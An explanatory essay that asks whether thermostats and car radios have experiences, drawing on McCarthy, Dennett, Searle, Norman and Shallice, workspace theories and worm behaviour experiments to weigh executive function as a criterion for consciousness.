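# Do thermostats and car radios have experiences? What theories based on executive function and their rivals imply

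## What a thermostat and a car radio do, and what it means to ask whether they have experiences

A thermostat switches a heater on and off to hold a room near a chosen temperature. A car radio picks one station out of the many whose waves reach its aerial and turns that station's signal into sound. Both devices take in signals, process them and produce outputs. Brains do too, and at least some of them come with experiences some of the time. Most people find it slightly silly to ask whether a thermostat or a radio has experiences, and answer no. A few philosophers are less sure. David Chalmers, for example, has argued that a thermostat might have an extremely simple experience. Anyone who answers no also needs a better reason than "it only processes signals", which would count against brains as well. One family of reasons appeals to executive function, meaning the control processes that select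 goals, hold and update information, inhibit habitual responses and switch between tasks.

### What the question is about

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is the felt side of mental life, such as the look of a red traffic light, the sourness of a lemon, or an ache in the knee. The usual definition goes back to Thomas Nagel, who proposed in 1974 that a creature has experiences when there is something it is like to be that creature. A person with toothache meets this definition, and the tooth presumably does not. To ask whether a thermostat has experiences is to ask whether there is something it is like to be a thermostat. Someone who answers yes need not think that its experience is rich or resembles anything human.

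Experience is distinct from other things that are called consciousness or that accompany it, such as intelligence and self-awareness. A pocket calculator is better at long division than nearly everybody, but nobody takes this as a sign that it feels anything when it divides. Most people suppose that a newborn baby feels hunger, though it can solve almost no problems. Self-awareness is the ability to represent oneself as a self, and a dog could feel pain in its paw without ever having had a thought about itself.

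Suffering requires unpleasant experience. A system that experienced only a uniform patch of grey would be conscious but would not suffer, so if a thermostat were conscious, it would not follow that people could hurt it.

The thermostat entered philosophy through an argument about belief. A belief is, roughly, a state that represents the world as being some way and helps to guide action. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, even though they aren't thinking about France.

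An engineer can know exactly how a thermostat works and still have no view on whether it has experiences. Answering that question requires a theory, and theories disagree about which facts about the device's workings matter. On a functional account, experience depends on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of. On a physical account, it depends on the system's physical causal structure, fields or living material, and not only on the function it performs. Suppose one thermostat senses temperature with a metal strip and another with an electronic sensor, and that the parts of each do corresponding jobs. A functional account implies the same answer for both. A physical account could in principle imply different answers for the two, and a different answer again for a brain that did the same jobs with living cells.

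### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20°C might turn the heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. In older mechanical thermostats, the sensor is a coil of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil winds or unwinds as the room's temperature changes. When the room cools to 19.5°C, the free end of the coil touches a fixed contact, current flows and the heater starts. A small magnet then holds the contact shut until the room reaches 20.5°C, when the coil pulls free and the heater stops.

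| Stage | Room temperature | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Cold morning | 18.0°C | On |
| Room warming | 20.0°C | Still on |
| Upper limit | 20.5°C | Switches off |
| Room cooling | 20.0°C | Still off |
| Lower limit | 19.5°C | Switches on |

The room is at 20.0°C in two of the rows, but the heater is on in one and off in the other, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last. Engineers call this dependence on history hysteresis, and it gives the thermostat one bit of memory. The band between the limits keeps the heater from switching on and off continually around 20°C and wearing out.

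The thermostat also forms a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its own later input. The heater warms the room, and the room's warmth moves the coil that controls the heater. The loop is slow because radiators keep giving off heat after the heater stops, so the room tends to drift past the upper limit. Some thermostats correct for this with an "anticipator", a thin wire that warms the coil slightly while the heater is running, so that the contact opens early. The wire only makes the coil a little warmer than the room, although the early shutoff looks like foresight from outside.

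A basic thermostat cannot detect whether its switching worked. If the boiler is broken, the contact stays shut and the room stays cold. The thermostat also never revises its target temperature, which changes only when somebody moves the lever.

### The car radio

Philosophers have no established argument about car radios in particular. The closest device in the literature is the compact-disc player, which also turns an encoded signal into sound. The radio is a useful second example because several things it does look, on the surface, more like what a mind does.

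Passing radio waves drive tiny alternating currents in the car's aerial, from every station in range at once. Suppose the driver has chosen an FM station at 98.0 MHz. The tuner generates a steady oscillation at 108.7 MHz and mixes it with the incoming currents, which shifts the chosen station to the difference between the two frequencies, 10.7 MHz. A neighbouring station at 98.2 MHz shifts to 10.5 MHz, and a filter that passes only frequencies close to 10.7 MHz suppresses it. An FM station encodes sound as small, rapid changes in the frequency of its wave, and the demodulator converts those changes back into a voltage that rises and falls as the original sound did. The amplifier enlarges this voltage until it can drive the loudspeaker, whose cone pushes the air.

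Two feedback loops keep reception steady as the car moves. Automatic gain control measures the strength of the received signal and adjusts the earlier amplifying stages, turning them down near a transmitter and up in a valley. *AM Tuner for Vehicle* (1990) describes a Fujitsu Ten chip in which such a circuit lets the receiver tune in remote stations while rejecting strong local signals. The other loop keeps the tuner's oscillator at the right frequency. A circuit divides the oscillator's 108.7 MHz signal by 1,087, which gives 100 kHz, and compares the result with a reference crystal that vibrates at 100 kHz. If the oscillator drifts, the mismatch produces a voltage that pushes it back. To move up to 98.1 MHz, the radio divides by 1,088 instead.

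A car radio's station memory can be as simple as a stored number that a preset button recalls. Many car radios store more, because FM stations in many countries send a small amount of digital data along with the sound, under a standard called the Radio Data System. The data include a code that identifies the station and a list of other frequencies that carry the same programme. When reception fades, the radio can try a frequency from the list, check that the code matches, and switch to it, often without the driver noticing.

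The same data stream lets the radio interrupt itself for traffic bulletins, which is the feature that most resembles attention. A station sends one signal when a bulletin starts and another when it ends. If the traffic function is on, the radio breaks off whatever it is playing. According to Volvo Cars' support page *Radio Data System functions (RDS)*, the radio pauses the CD player, plays the bulletin at a preset volume, and then returns to the earlier source and volume. Alarms can interrupt traffic bulletins, and both can interrupt programme types the driver has asked for, such as news. The driver can cancel any of these interruptions with a button. According to the manual entry *TA* ("traffic announcement"), if the volume is below 20 or the sound is muted, the radio raises the volume to 20 for the bulletin and then restores the old setting.

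So the radio keeps a record of what it was doing, switches to something with higher priority, and then resumes. A person who stops reading to respond to a smoke alarm fits the same description. The radio does this with a signal from the broadcaster, a priority order set by the manufacturer, and a couple of stored settings. It doesn't respond to the bulletin's content, so a report of a blocked road 200 miles behind the car would also interrupt the music.

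### How the thermostat became a stock example

Philosophical discussion of thermostats began with McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) maintained that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to a simple thermostat. The thermostat in his example turns the heat off a degree above its setting and on a degree below. He allowed it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat was on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what its own beliefs were.

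McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to credit a thermostat with beliefs to understand it, and that he insisted on doing so partly to be provocative. His interest was in method. He thought people credit a system with beliefs to express briefly what they know about its state and to predict what it will do, and that this is most useful when they cannot see how the system works. In one example, the upstairs of his own house was too hot, and he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, but thinking in terms of beliefs had helped put the possible faults in a sensible order.

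McCarthy also set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a system. The beliefs should be consistent, change reasonably with what the system observes, and lead to action that serves its goal. They should also be no more numerous than the system's behaviour calls for, and a stone's behaviour calls for none. Complexity alone is not enough. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to credit them with beliefs or goals.

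The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that McCarthy's thermostat has beliefs. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) mainly argues that running the right program is not enough to give a machine a mind. Searle imagined himself in a room, matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by rules written in English. His answers pass for a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He also objected that real beliefs have conditions under which they are true, and that people hold them strongly or weakly, nervously or dogmatically, whereas the "hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for having them. If thermostats, tape recorders and light switches had beliefs, he argued, mind would be everywhere, and a science of mind could no longer explain what sets minds apart. Searle openly asserted, without arguing for it, the premise that people have beliefs, thermostats do not,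 and any theory that implies otherwise is false, so his objection will not persuade anyone who doubts that premise. He gave a physical explanation of why brains understand and programs do not. Brains have particular causal powers that come from their biology, and whether some other material could have them too is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could run on something other than chlorophyll.

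McCarthy thought that Searle had misread him. In a short draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he denied that crediting a thermostat with beliefs means crediting telephones and light switches with them too. He thought we should credit something with beliefs only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows. For example, a child who hears that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool" it into turning off the furnace learns something true and useful. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented a number system just to handle those two, but any decent number system includes them.

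Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this practice into a theory of what belief is. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On this theory, something is a believer if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, and there is nothing more to being one. A lectern doesn't qualify, because the prediction that it will stay where it is, though always right, is one people already had without treating it as an agent that wants to stay there.

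The thermostat barely qualifies, and Dennett acknowledged that this means little. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor, so its states are hardly about temperature at all. He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye to spot shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and its states would be more definitely about heat and about this room. Dennett found "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to a person, only differences of degree, but these are so large that understanding a thermostat teaches us very little about how a person works.

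*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition", which allows us to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" does. A simple thermostat does badly on this test because one explanation, in terms of a coil and a contact, covers all its switching.

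Even if McCarthy and Dennett are right that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, it doesn't follow that the thermostat feels cold, or feels anything. In their sense of "belief", this is a claim about how the device responds to temperature, what its switching achieves and how well people can predict it, and the table above already includes everything it implies. To conclude that the thermostat has feelings, one would need the further premise that whatever has beliefs in this thin sense has experiences, and successful predictions don't support that premise. McCarthy came nearest to bridging the gap in a glossary entry on consciousness, which defines awareness as belief in certain sentences. By that definition the thermostat is aware that the room is too cold, but this only renames the belief. Some philosophers hold that no question about experience remains once all the functions are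 explained. Even they have to say which functions count, and the functions that lead McCarthy and Dennett to credit a thermostat with beliefs are about as few as possible.

A lack of beliefs also does not show that something has no experiences. Searle may be right that thermostats have no beliefs, but an infant might feel warmth without believing anything about the temperature.

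## What executive function is and how theories connect it to experience

People can drive a familiar road while thinking about something else, but they have to concentrate when it is closed and they need another way home. Psychologists have long linked consciousness with moments like this, when habit is not enough. We can therefore ask whether thermostats and radios have the control processes that people rely on when habit fails, rather than whether they have beliefs, which McCarthy was willing to grant even to a thermostat. Lacking those processes would rule out experience only if experience requires them, and the main theories disagree about whether it does.

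### The components of executive function

Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, studied three executive functions that psychologists often propose.

Inhibition holds back a strong habitual response. In the Stroop test, for example, people who see the word "red" in green ink have to say "green", despite their habit of reading the word. Updating replaces old information in working memory, the small store of information a person is currently using. Someone keeping track of the last four letters of a list has to drop one letter each time another arrives. Shifting means moving between tasks, such as adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. Each switch takes measurable time, especially when people have to remember for themselves which task comes next.

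These functions are hard to measure because they work only by acting on other processes. A poor Stroop score, for example, could come from weak inhibition or from slowness at naming colours. Miyake and colleagues therefore gave 137 students several tasks for each function and used statistics to extract what those tasks had in common. The three functions were moderately correlated but clearly separable. Performance on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, depended mostly on shifting, while performance on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle depended mostly on inhibition. The ability to do two tasks at once was not related to any of the three, so the list is probably incomplete.

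Later researchers have not agreed on a list of executive functions. A systematic review with the same main title, *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, covered 46 samples and 9,756 people and found that the number of separable functions varied with age. For preschool children, researchers most often settled on one or two. Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues suggest that the usual three may be skills at the particular kinds of test psychologists use to measure them, rather than general abilities. Saying that a device "has no executive function" is therefore vague without specifying which functions are meant. If the functions are separable, a system might have one and lack the others.

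### How habit and supervision share control

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed a two-level model of action control. The lower level consists of schemas, stored programs for well-learned actions such as braking, changing gear or turning a corner. Each active schema has an activation value, and when that value passes a threshold, the schema controls the relevant movements. The value depends partly on larger schemas (the one for driving activates those for steering, braking and turning), partly on the person's motives, and partly on how well the situation matches the conditions that normally trigger the action. Schemas that need the same muscles or mental processes lower one another's values, so a person is unlikely to start two incompatible actions at once. This competition, which Norman and Shallice call contention scheduling, needs no deliberate attention.

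The upper level, the supervisory attentional system, monitors behaviour and can raise or lower the activation values of schemas, but it cannot select an action directly. When it stops adjusting a schema's value, that value returns to normal.

Suppose a driver turns right at a junction every evening to go home, but today has to turn left to buy milk. The numbers in the table are made up. A schema needs a value of 8 to take control, and for simplicity the table leaves out how the two schemas affect each other.

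| Source of activation | Right turn, to home | Left turn, to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Schema for driving | 3 | 3 |
| Match with the junction | 6 | 2 |
| Total without supervision | 9 | 5 |
| Supervisory system | −4 | +5 |
| Total with supervision | 5 | 10 |

Without supervision, the driver turns right because the familiar junction closely matches the conditions for a right turn. The supervisory system reverses the result by lowering the value for the right turn and raising the value for the alternative. If the driver becomes absorbed in a conversation just before the junction, the supervisory contribution falls to zero, and the driver turns right and gets home without milk.

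Norman and Shallice call slips like this capture errors. In a case they take from the psychologist James Reason, a man went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had stopped to put on his gardening boots and jacket. In another case, either Norman or Shallice decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, then took one anyway after a brief lapse of attention.

On this model, people need supervision when they plan or make decisions, when something goes wrong partway through an action, when an action is new, poorly learned, dangerous or technically difficult, and when they have to overcome a strong habit or a temptation. Norman and Shallice identified will with the supervisory system's direction of action, which makes it a matter of degree. Lifting an arm takes almost no will, while getting out of bed can take a great deal. Supervision is slow, and it can make a skilled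 action clumsy by forcing it to proceed one step at a time.

Some of the evidence for the model comes from people with damage to the prefrontal regions, at the front of the brain. When the rule changes in the card-sorting test, they tend to keep using the old one even after the examiner tells them they are wrong. They also tend to be distractible, which looks like the opposite problem. According to the model, both problems come from weak supervision. When one schema is much stronger than the rest, nothing stops it from repeating, and when several are about equally strong, small changes in the surroundings decide which takes over. But the connection with the frontal lobes is loose. Miyake and colleagues note that some patients with frontal damage do well on executive tests and that some with damage elsewhere do badly. In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper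 and Shallice made the lower level precise enough to run as a computer model.

The model is not a theory of experience, and Norman and Shallice set aside the question of how consciousness corresponds to its mechanisms. In one of their examples, a skilled athlete may concentrate on an opponent while being fully aware of hitting the ball automatically, and so be aware of an action that the supervisory system is not directing.

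### Consciousness as the input that selects a goal

An earlier proposal, in Shallice's *The dual functions of consciousness* (1972), tied consciousness to control more closely. It held that the mind has many action systems, which resemble plans. Several can be weakly active at once, but only one can be fully active. A "selector input" determines which system dominates and sets its goal, and Shallice suggested that this input's properties correspond to those of consciousness. In the driver's case, the selector input would make the shopping plan dominant and set its goal of getting milk, which would be the conscious content.

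This comes very close to locating consciousness in an executive component, but two things can share properties without being identical. If people can pursue only one main goal at a time and can think consciously about only one, the selector's input and consciousness might be the same thing, or the selector might take its goals from contents that became conscious somewhere else.

In *Introspective physicalism as an approach to the science of consciousness*, Jack and Shallice (2001) later suggested how experiments could identify the relevant processes. Researchers would look for tasks in which people cannot act intentionally on a stimulus unless they are aware of it, and then model the processes behind those tasks.

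### The global workspace

In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, Baars (1988) started from contrasts between what people do consciously and what they do unconsciously. People unconsciously work out the grammar of hundreds of sentences a day, but hardly anyone can do this consciously without pencil and paper. Conscious processes are slow, prone to error and limited to a few unrelated items at once, but they can deal with almost any subject and bring together information that otherwise stays separate.

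Baars explained these contrasts with a global workspace, a store of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes. Each process works unconsciously on its own kind of problem, such as analysing speech or planning movements. Processes compete, alone or in cooperation, to place messages in the workspace. In the first version of the theory, conscious events are those that take place in the workspace. Baars compared it to a hall full of experts who share no technical language and communicate through one large blackboard.

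He also uses the example of a forgotten trip to the grocery store. On his account, the goal of going to the store has to become conscious at the critical junction to be available to the processes that would otherwise carry out the usual drive.

Baars also cites experiments by Dawson and Furedy on whether people can connect two unrelated events without being conscious of the connection. People heard a tone in background noise and then received a moderate electric shock. Normally they learn within a few trials that the tone signals the shock, and their skin conductance rises as soon as they hear it. The experimenters told another group that the task was to detect the tone and that the shock only marked the start of a new trial. This group received the same tones and shocks but never developed the response. Baars concluded that people have to be conscious of the relation between two events to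 learn it. But both groups were conscious of the tone and the shock. They differed in what they believed about the relation, and the result does not show that the belief had to be conscious.

The workspace is not an executive. Baars wrote that a true distributed system has "no central executive", and he compared the executives that do exist in the brain to a government that regulates a market economy. He listed decision-making, or the "executive function", as one of nine functions of consciousness, along with others such as learning, correcting errors and forming analogies. On his view, when automatic processes cannot settle a choice, making it conscious allows many unconscious processes to contribute "votes" for or against an option.

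Baars's theory also includes more than broadcasting. In a preface to the 2011 edition, he complained that many discussions cover only a fifth of it, because there may be five necessary conditions for a conscious event. One condition, which he adds late in the book, is interaction with a "self-system", the stable background of a person's goals and expectations. Part of this system provides "an executive of sorts" for voluntary action, so something like an executive does enter the theory as a condition of consciousness. But he says the condition holds at least if the information is to be reportable and usable, which leaves room for experiences that nobody can report or use.

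### The neuronal workspace and ignition

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed the workspace idea into a hypothesis about the brain. Dennett (2001) reproduces a summary by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* On their account, many specialised networks process information unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information enters the workspace when attention amplifies the activity of the neurons that represent it. The activity spreads through neurons with long-distance connections and becomes coherent across much of the brain. If the activity lasts long enough, the information becomes available for categorising what the person perceives, for long-term memory, for evaluation and for intentional action. Dehaene and Naccache propose that people experience this global availability as a conscious state.

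Dehaene's group uses the word "ignition" for the sudden, self-sustaining rise in activity that makes information globally available. A very faint flash of light might briefly excite the brain's visual areas and leave no further trace. With a slightly stronger flash, the activity can reach distant areas that send signals back to the visual areas and keep the activity there going. The change is abrupt, and the activity either sustains itself or dies out.

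In this version attention does the amplifying, and the summary calls it "top-down". Dennett warned against taking that phrase literally, as if an executive were in charge of consciousness. He thinks the brain has no single summit, and that top-down attention is the net result of many processes that compete and cooperate. He compared consciousness to fame. A first-time novelist may have a magazine cover and a television appearance arranged, but he does not become famous if an earthquake takes over the news that week. Fame consists in its effects on other people. Similarly, Dennett holds that a content is conscious because of its actual effects on the rest of the brain, and that there is no further quality to explain. The only executive he recognises is a coalition of successive influential contents, which can control what happens for a while.

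Dennett also found the basic idea in a remark that McCarthy made in 1959, two decades before his article on thermostats. Discussing a computer design made up of competing "demons", McCarthy suggested that what goes on inside the demons might correspond to unconscious thought, and what they shout for one another to hear might correspond to conscious thought. The remark sets no minimum number of demons, and philosophers have asked whether a handful of connected units would be enough for consciousness.

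Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, applied the distinction between functional and physical accounts to global availability. Consciousness is the role of making information globally available on a functional account, and the biological phenomenon that fills this role in the brain on a physical one. Someone who holds the physical account can therefore accept all of Dehaene's findings about people and still deny that a machine with the same kind of availability would have experiences.

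### Conflicts over voluntary muscles

Passive frame theory gives consciousness a much smaller role. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues point out in *Passive frame theory* that people can deliberately hold their breath, blink or swallow, all of which involve skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the body. People cannot deliberately control their pupils or the later stages of digestion, which use smooth muscle, and they are not normally conscious of what those muscles are doing. The brain also resolves conflicts between sight and hearing before anything becomes conscious. By contrast, someone carrying a dish that is too hot is aware of wanting both to drop it and to hold on.

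On this theory, unconscious processes produce the contents of a conscious field, which is everything a person is conscious of at one moment, including sights, smells and urges. The mechanisms that control skeletal muscle are also unconscious. They respond to the field as a whole, so each content affects the response to the others. For example, an animal resting in a warm cave may ignore the opening until it smells smoke, then leave through it. Morsella and colleagues do not try to explain how neurons produce experience.

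The driver's urge to follow the usual road and thought of the milk would both be in the field, and which way the driver turns would depend on both. If the thought of the milk is missing, the driver notices nothing wrong, because noticing would require another content about what was missing.

In Baars's and Dehaene's theories, the workspace broadcasts to processes that interpret the world and produce further thoughts. Morsella and colleagues instead think that the conscious field influences only the mechanisms of action, and that one conscious thought does not lead directly to another. In their view, the field is not an executive, because it does not deliberate or choose. They also think that much of high-level executive processing is unconscious.

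They point out that holding one's breath never becomes unconscious, however much a person practises. This counts against the idea that people need consciousness only for new or poorly learned tasks, but it is less of a problem for a theory that links consciousness with supervision in general. The urge to breathe is so strong that resisting it may always take supervision, and Norman and Shallice included resisting strong urges among the supervisory system's functions from the start.

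### What follows if a device has no executive function

A theory could connect executive function with experience by making any of three claims:

- Executive function is necessary for experience. Nothing has experiences without it.
- Executive function is sufficient for experience. Anything that has it has experiences.
- Executive function is only evidence of experience. Systems that have it are more likely to have experiences, but there may be exceptions in both directions.

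Suppose that a device has no executive function. If executive function is necessary for experience, one can argue as follows:

1. Anything that has experiences has executive function.
2. The device has no executive function.
3. Therefore, the device has no experiences.

This argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. If the first premise were instead that anything with executive function has experiences, the conclusion would not follow. All dogs are mammals and a cat is not a dog, but a cat is still a mammal. Similarly, a device without executive function might have experiences for some other reason.

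If executive function is only evidence of experience, a system that lacks it is less likely to have experiences. How much less likely depends on how common executive function is among systems that have experiences and among those that do not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have experiences, and that 160 of those 200 have executive function, as do 80 of the other 800. Then 40 of the 760 systems without executive function have experiences, so learning that a system lacks executive function reduces the probability that it has experiences from 20% to about 5%.

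The drop could also be tiny. Suppose most of the 200 systems with experiences in this imaginary population are very simple, so that only 20 of them have executive function, along with 8 of the other 800. Of the 972 systems that lack executive function, 180 have experiences, which is about 19%, compared with 20% of the whole population. Finding executive function in a system would still be good evidence of experience, because 20 of the 28 systems that have it are conscious, but failing to find it would be almost no evidence against experience.

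Morsella and colleagues hold that adaptive voluntary action requires consciousness, and Jack and Shallice look for intentional actions that people cannot perform without awareness. Neither view implies that consciousness requires such actions, just as needing a licence to drive legally does not imply that people who never drive have no licence. The philosopher Nicholas Shea and the psychologist Chris Frith doubt even that tasks require consciousness. *Symposium on Shea and Frith* says they think that consciousness facilitates certain mental functions, and that researchers should not be looking for tasks that necessitate it. If they are right, a system's performance on executive tasks could be evidence of consciousness but not proof.

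To rule out experience in a device, one needs a theory of what consciousness itself requires. Baars and Dennett both offer theories on which it chiefly requires global availability. Someone who accepts Dennett's account can argue that a device has no experiences because none of its information is globally available. On that account, the lack of an executive would rule out experience only if global availability requires an executive.

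Anyone who thinks that experience requires executive function also has to say whether a system must be using it during the experience or need only have the capacity for it. The athlete who is aware of hitting the ball automatically is a problem for the view that supervision must be in use, but not for the view that the capacity is enough, since athletes have that capacity. A device that lacks the capacity meets neither requirement. It is harder to establish whether experience requires executive function at all, which depends partly on whether experience and executive control can occur without each other in people. Someone who is certain that a device lacks executive function, but only 70% confident that experience requires it, can be at least 70% confident that the device has no experiences. To be more confident than that, they would need some other reason to think that the device has none.

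## What the thermostat and the radio lack when judged by executive function

The table sets a strict standard for each component of executive function, because under a looser one almost any device with a switch would qualify. A thermostat would "inhibit" the heater while the room cools from 20.5°C to 19.5°C, and a radio would "switch tasks" when a traffic bulletin starts. The table also includes global availability, which workspace theories require, and monitoring of one's own states, which Baars lists among the functions of consciousness. The verdicts on the radio are inferences from its circuits and manuals, since the literature on executive function doesn't discuss car radios.

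| Component | What would count | Thermostat | Car radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal selection | Changing which goal to pursue as needs and circumstances change | One target, which a person sets | A fixed order: alarms, then traffic, then news |
| Inhibition | Holding back a strong habitual response that conflicts with the current goal | No response to hold back | A filter that always blocks the same band |
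| Updating | Replacing stored items as a task makes them irrelevant | One bit: which limit the room crossed last | Stored stations, and the source and volume to return to |
| Switching | Moving between tasks that have different rules | Heater on or off, under a single rule | Leaves the CD for a bulletin, then returns |
| Global availability | Many processes can use one item for different purposes | The coil's position affects only the heater's switch | The bulletin signal affects source and volume, each in one fixed way |
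| Monitoring its own states | Registering how well it is doing, and using this in more than one way | None | Checks its oscillator and the new station's code |

The basic thermostat falls far short on every row of the table. It has nothing like inhibition, for example. When the temperature is falling and reaches 20.0°C, the heater is still off because the coil has not yet reached the contact. No part of the device is pushing to turn the heater on while another part holds it back. In the Stroop test, by contrast, people have to overcome the habit of reading, which slows them down even when they answer correctly.

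The radio's filter suppresses the neighbouring station's signal. But the radio never had a tendency to play that station, and the filter works the same way whichever station the driver picks.

The radio does better on monitoring, because it corrects its own oscillator and can detect whether a move to another frequency has worked. But each check has only one use. If the oscillator drifted every day at noon, the radio would correct it each time without ever detecting the pattern.

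### Traffic bulletins, stored stations and thermostats that learn

The traffic function is the closest thing the radio has to executive function. Music, news, bulletins and alarms share one loudspeaker, and the radio plays whichever ranks highest. This is a crude version of the competition among schemas in Norman and Shallice's model, except that a schema's activation depends on the situation and the person's motives, while the radio's ranking is fixed. More importantly, that competition is the part of the model that runs without supervision, so the radio has at most something like a habit. When the ranking gives a bad result, for example because a football match is in its last minute or a child has just fallen asleep in the back, the driver has to do the supervisory system's job by pressing the cancel button.

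To return to the CD afterwards, the radio has to store what it was playing and how loudly. This record resembles working memory more than a preset station does, because the radio keeps it briefly and for a purpose. But the radio can use the record only to return to the CD, whereas a driver who remembers that a CD was playing can use that fact to answer a passenger's question, decide to skip a track, or look for the empty case.

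The signal that starts a bulletin is a harder case because it pauses the disc, changes the source and sets the volume. One piece of information affects several parts of the system at once, which resembles a very small global workspace. But each part can respond to the signal in only one way and can't receive anything else by the same route. A workspace would also make the information available to processes that have never dealt with its subject before. The radio sends the content of the bulletin only to the loudspeaker, so news of a closed road cannot affect which station the radio chooses, how loudly it plays or what it stores.

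A programmable thermostat follows times and temperatures that somebody has entered. A learning thermostat, such as the Nest model that went on sale in 2011, uses people's adjustments to build and change its own schedule. If a household turns the heating up to 20°C at 6.30 every morning and down to 16°C at ten every night, the thermostat starts making both changes by itself after some days.

In the two-level model's terms, a learning thermostat has acquired a habit and can make something like a capture error, such as heating the house at 6.30 on a public holiday while everybody is asleep. Some of these thermostats also have a motion sensor and lower the temperature when nobody seems to be at home. One process then overrides a response that another has learned, which is closer to inhibition than anything in a basic thermostat or a radio. But the override is a fixed rule. If someone is ill in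 bed, out of the sensor's range, the house gets cold until a person turns the heating back up.

A learning thermostat can learn things its designers did not know, such as when a particular household gets up, but they fixed in advance the kind of thing it can learn, which is mostly times and temperatures. If somebody leaves a window open in January and the heater runs all day, the thermostat might record that the house is slow to warm up, but it cannot represent an open window or try anything other than more heat. A person would look for the draught. People also have limits on what they can learn, so this is a difference of degree, though a very large one.

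A learning thermostat designed to save energy has two conflicting goals, comfort and low cost. We can count a goal as a system's own to the extent that the system's condition and history change how much weight the goal has. This standard doesn't require the system to feel anything about the goal, so it doesn't assume an answer to whether the system has experiences. By this standard, the balance between comfort and cost belongs mostly to the owner and the manufacturer. *The value of consciousness* (2025) makes a related distinction, holding that all organisms act for reasons that evolution has shaped, but that some also act for reasons of their own, sometimes even to their own detriment.

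### A worm that seeks a temperature

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, also responds to temperature, but it moves rather than heating its surroundings. It has no innate preferred temperature. A worm that has lived with food at 15°C will later move towards 15°C.

Takeishi, Yeon and colleagues (2020), in *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*, tested how hunger affects this preference. They raised worms at either 15°C or 25°C, then placed them at the 20°C point of a surface that ran from cooler to warmer. Some worms had had food for the previous three hours and others had not. The fed worms moved towards the temperature they were raised at, but most of the starved worms did not. Starved worms raised at 25°C stayed near the starting point. Those raised at 15°C turned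 and reversed more than usual, and only some eventually reached the cooler side.

On a plate that was 20°C throughout, the starved worms moved about as fast as fed worms and spread out just as widely, so weakness alone does not explain their behavior. In a related test, an hour of feeding restored the preference for cooler temperatures. Dead bacteria worked as food, but bacteria on the lid of the plate, which the worms could smell but not eat, did not help. *Neural Coding of Thermal Preferences in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Matsuyama and Mori, 2020) also reports that starved worms lose the attraction. The study used a similar design, with three hours at 20°C with or without food and 50 to 120 worms in each test.

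Takeishi's group then looked for where hunger acts. The worm's main temperature-sensing neurons responded almost identically in fed and starved animals. But in starved worms, a different pair of neurons, which mainly detect smells, responded more to temperature and disrupted the usual steering. When the group silenced that pair during the test, starved worms moved towards cooler temperatures again. So the worms still remembered the temperature after three hours without food, and hunger had only stopped them from acting on it. Matsuyama and Mori instead attribute the effect to a change in timing between the temperature-sensing neurons and the neurons they connect to. On both accounts, the same temperature leads to different behaviour depending on whether the animal has eaten. A thermostat has nothing like this, because its own condition gives it no reason to want the room warmer or cooler.

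Researchers disagree about whether the worm has learned to associate a temperature with food. *The Intersection of Aging, Longevity Pathways, and Learning and Memory* describes experiments by Chi and colleagues in which worms raised at 25°C did not move towards 25°C, and worms starved at 25°C did not avoid warmth. Chi and colleagues concluded that the behaviour is not associative learning. Two other studies, using different training, found both effects. The silencing experiment suggests that a short fast can change the worm's behaviour without changing what it has learned, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

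Worms also turn down food. In *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*, Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025) put worms for an hour among small patches of bacteria about 20 times thinner than those they were used to. The worms slowed down at the edge of a patch, so they had evidently detected it. At first they usually left within two minutes, but after about ten minutes of the experiment they became more likely to stay. Further experiments varied the density of the patches and brought the total to 443 worms. The results fitted a model in which a worm's choice depends on its hunger, the patch it has just reached and the patches it has visited recently.

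The worm has several features that both devices lack, but these experiments don't show that it has executive function. Its needs change what it pursues, its experience changes what it seeks, and it can pass up food it has detected. But in Norman and Shallice's model, motives affect the competition among schemas at the lower level without any supervision, and hunger that cancels a temperature preference fits that description well. None of the experiments tested whether a worm can hold back an established response because the current task calls for a different one, as people do in the Stroop test.

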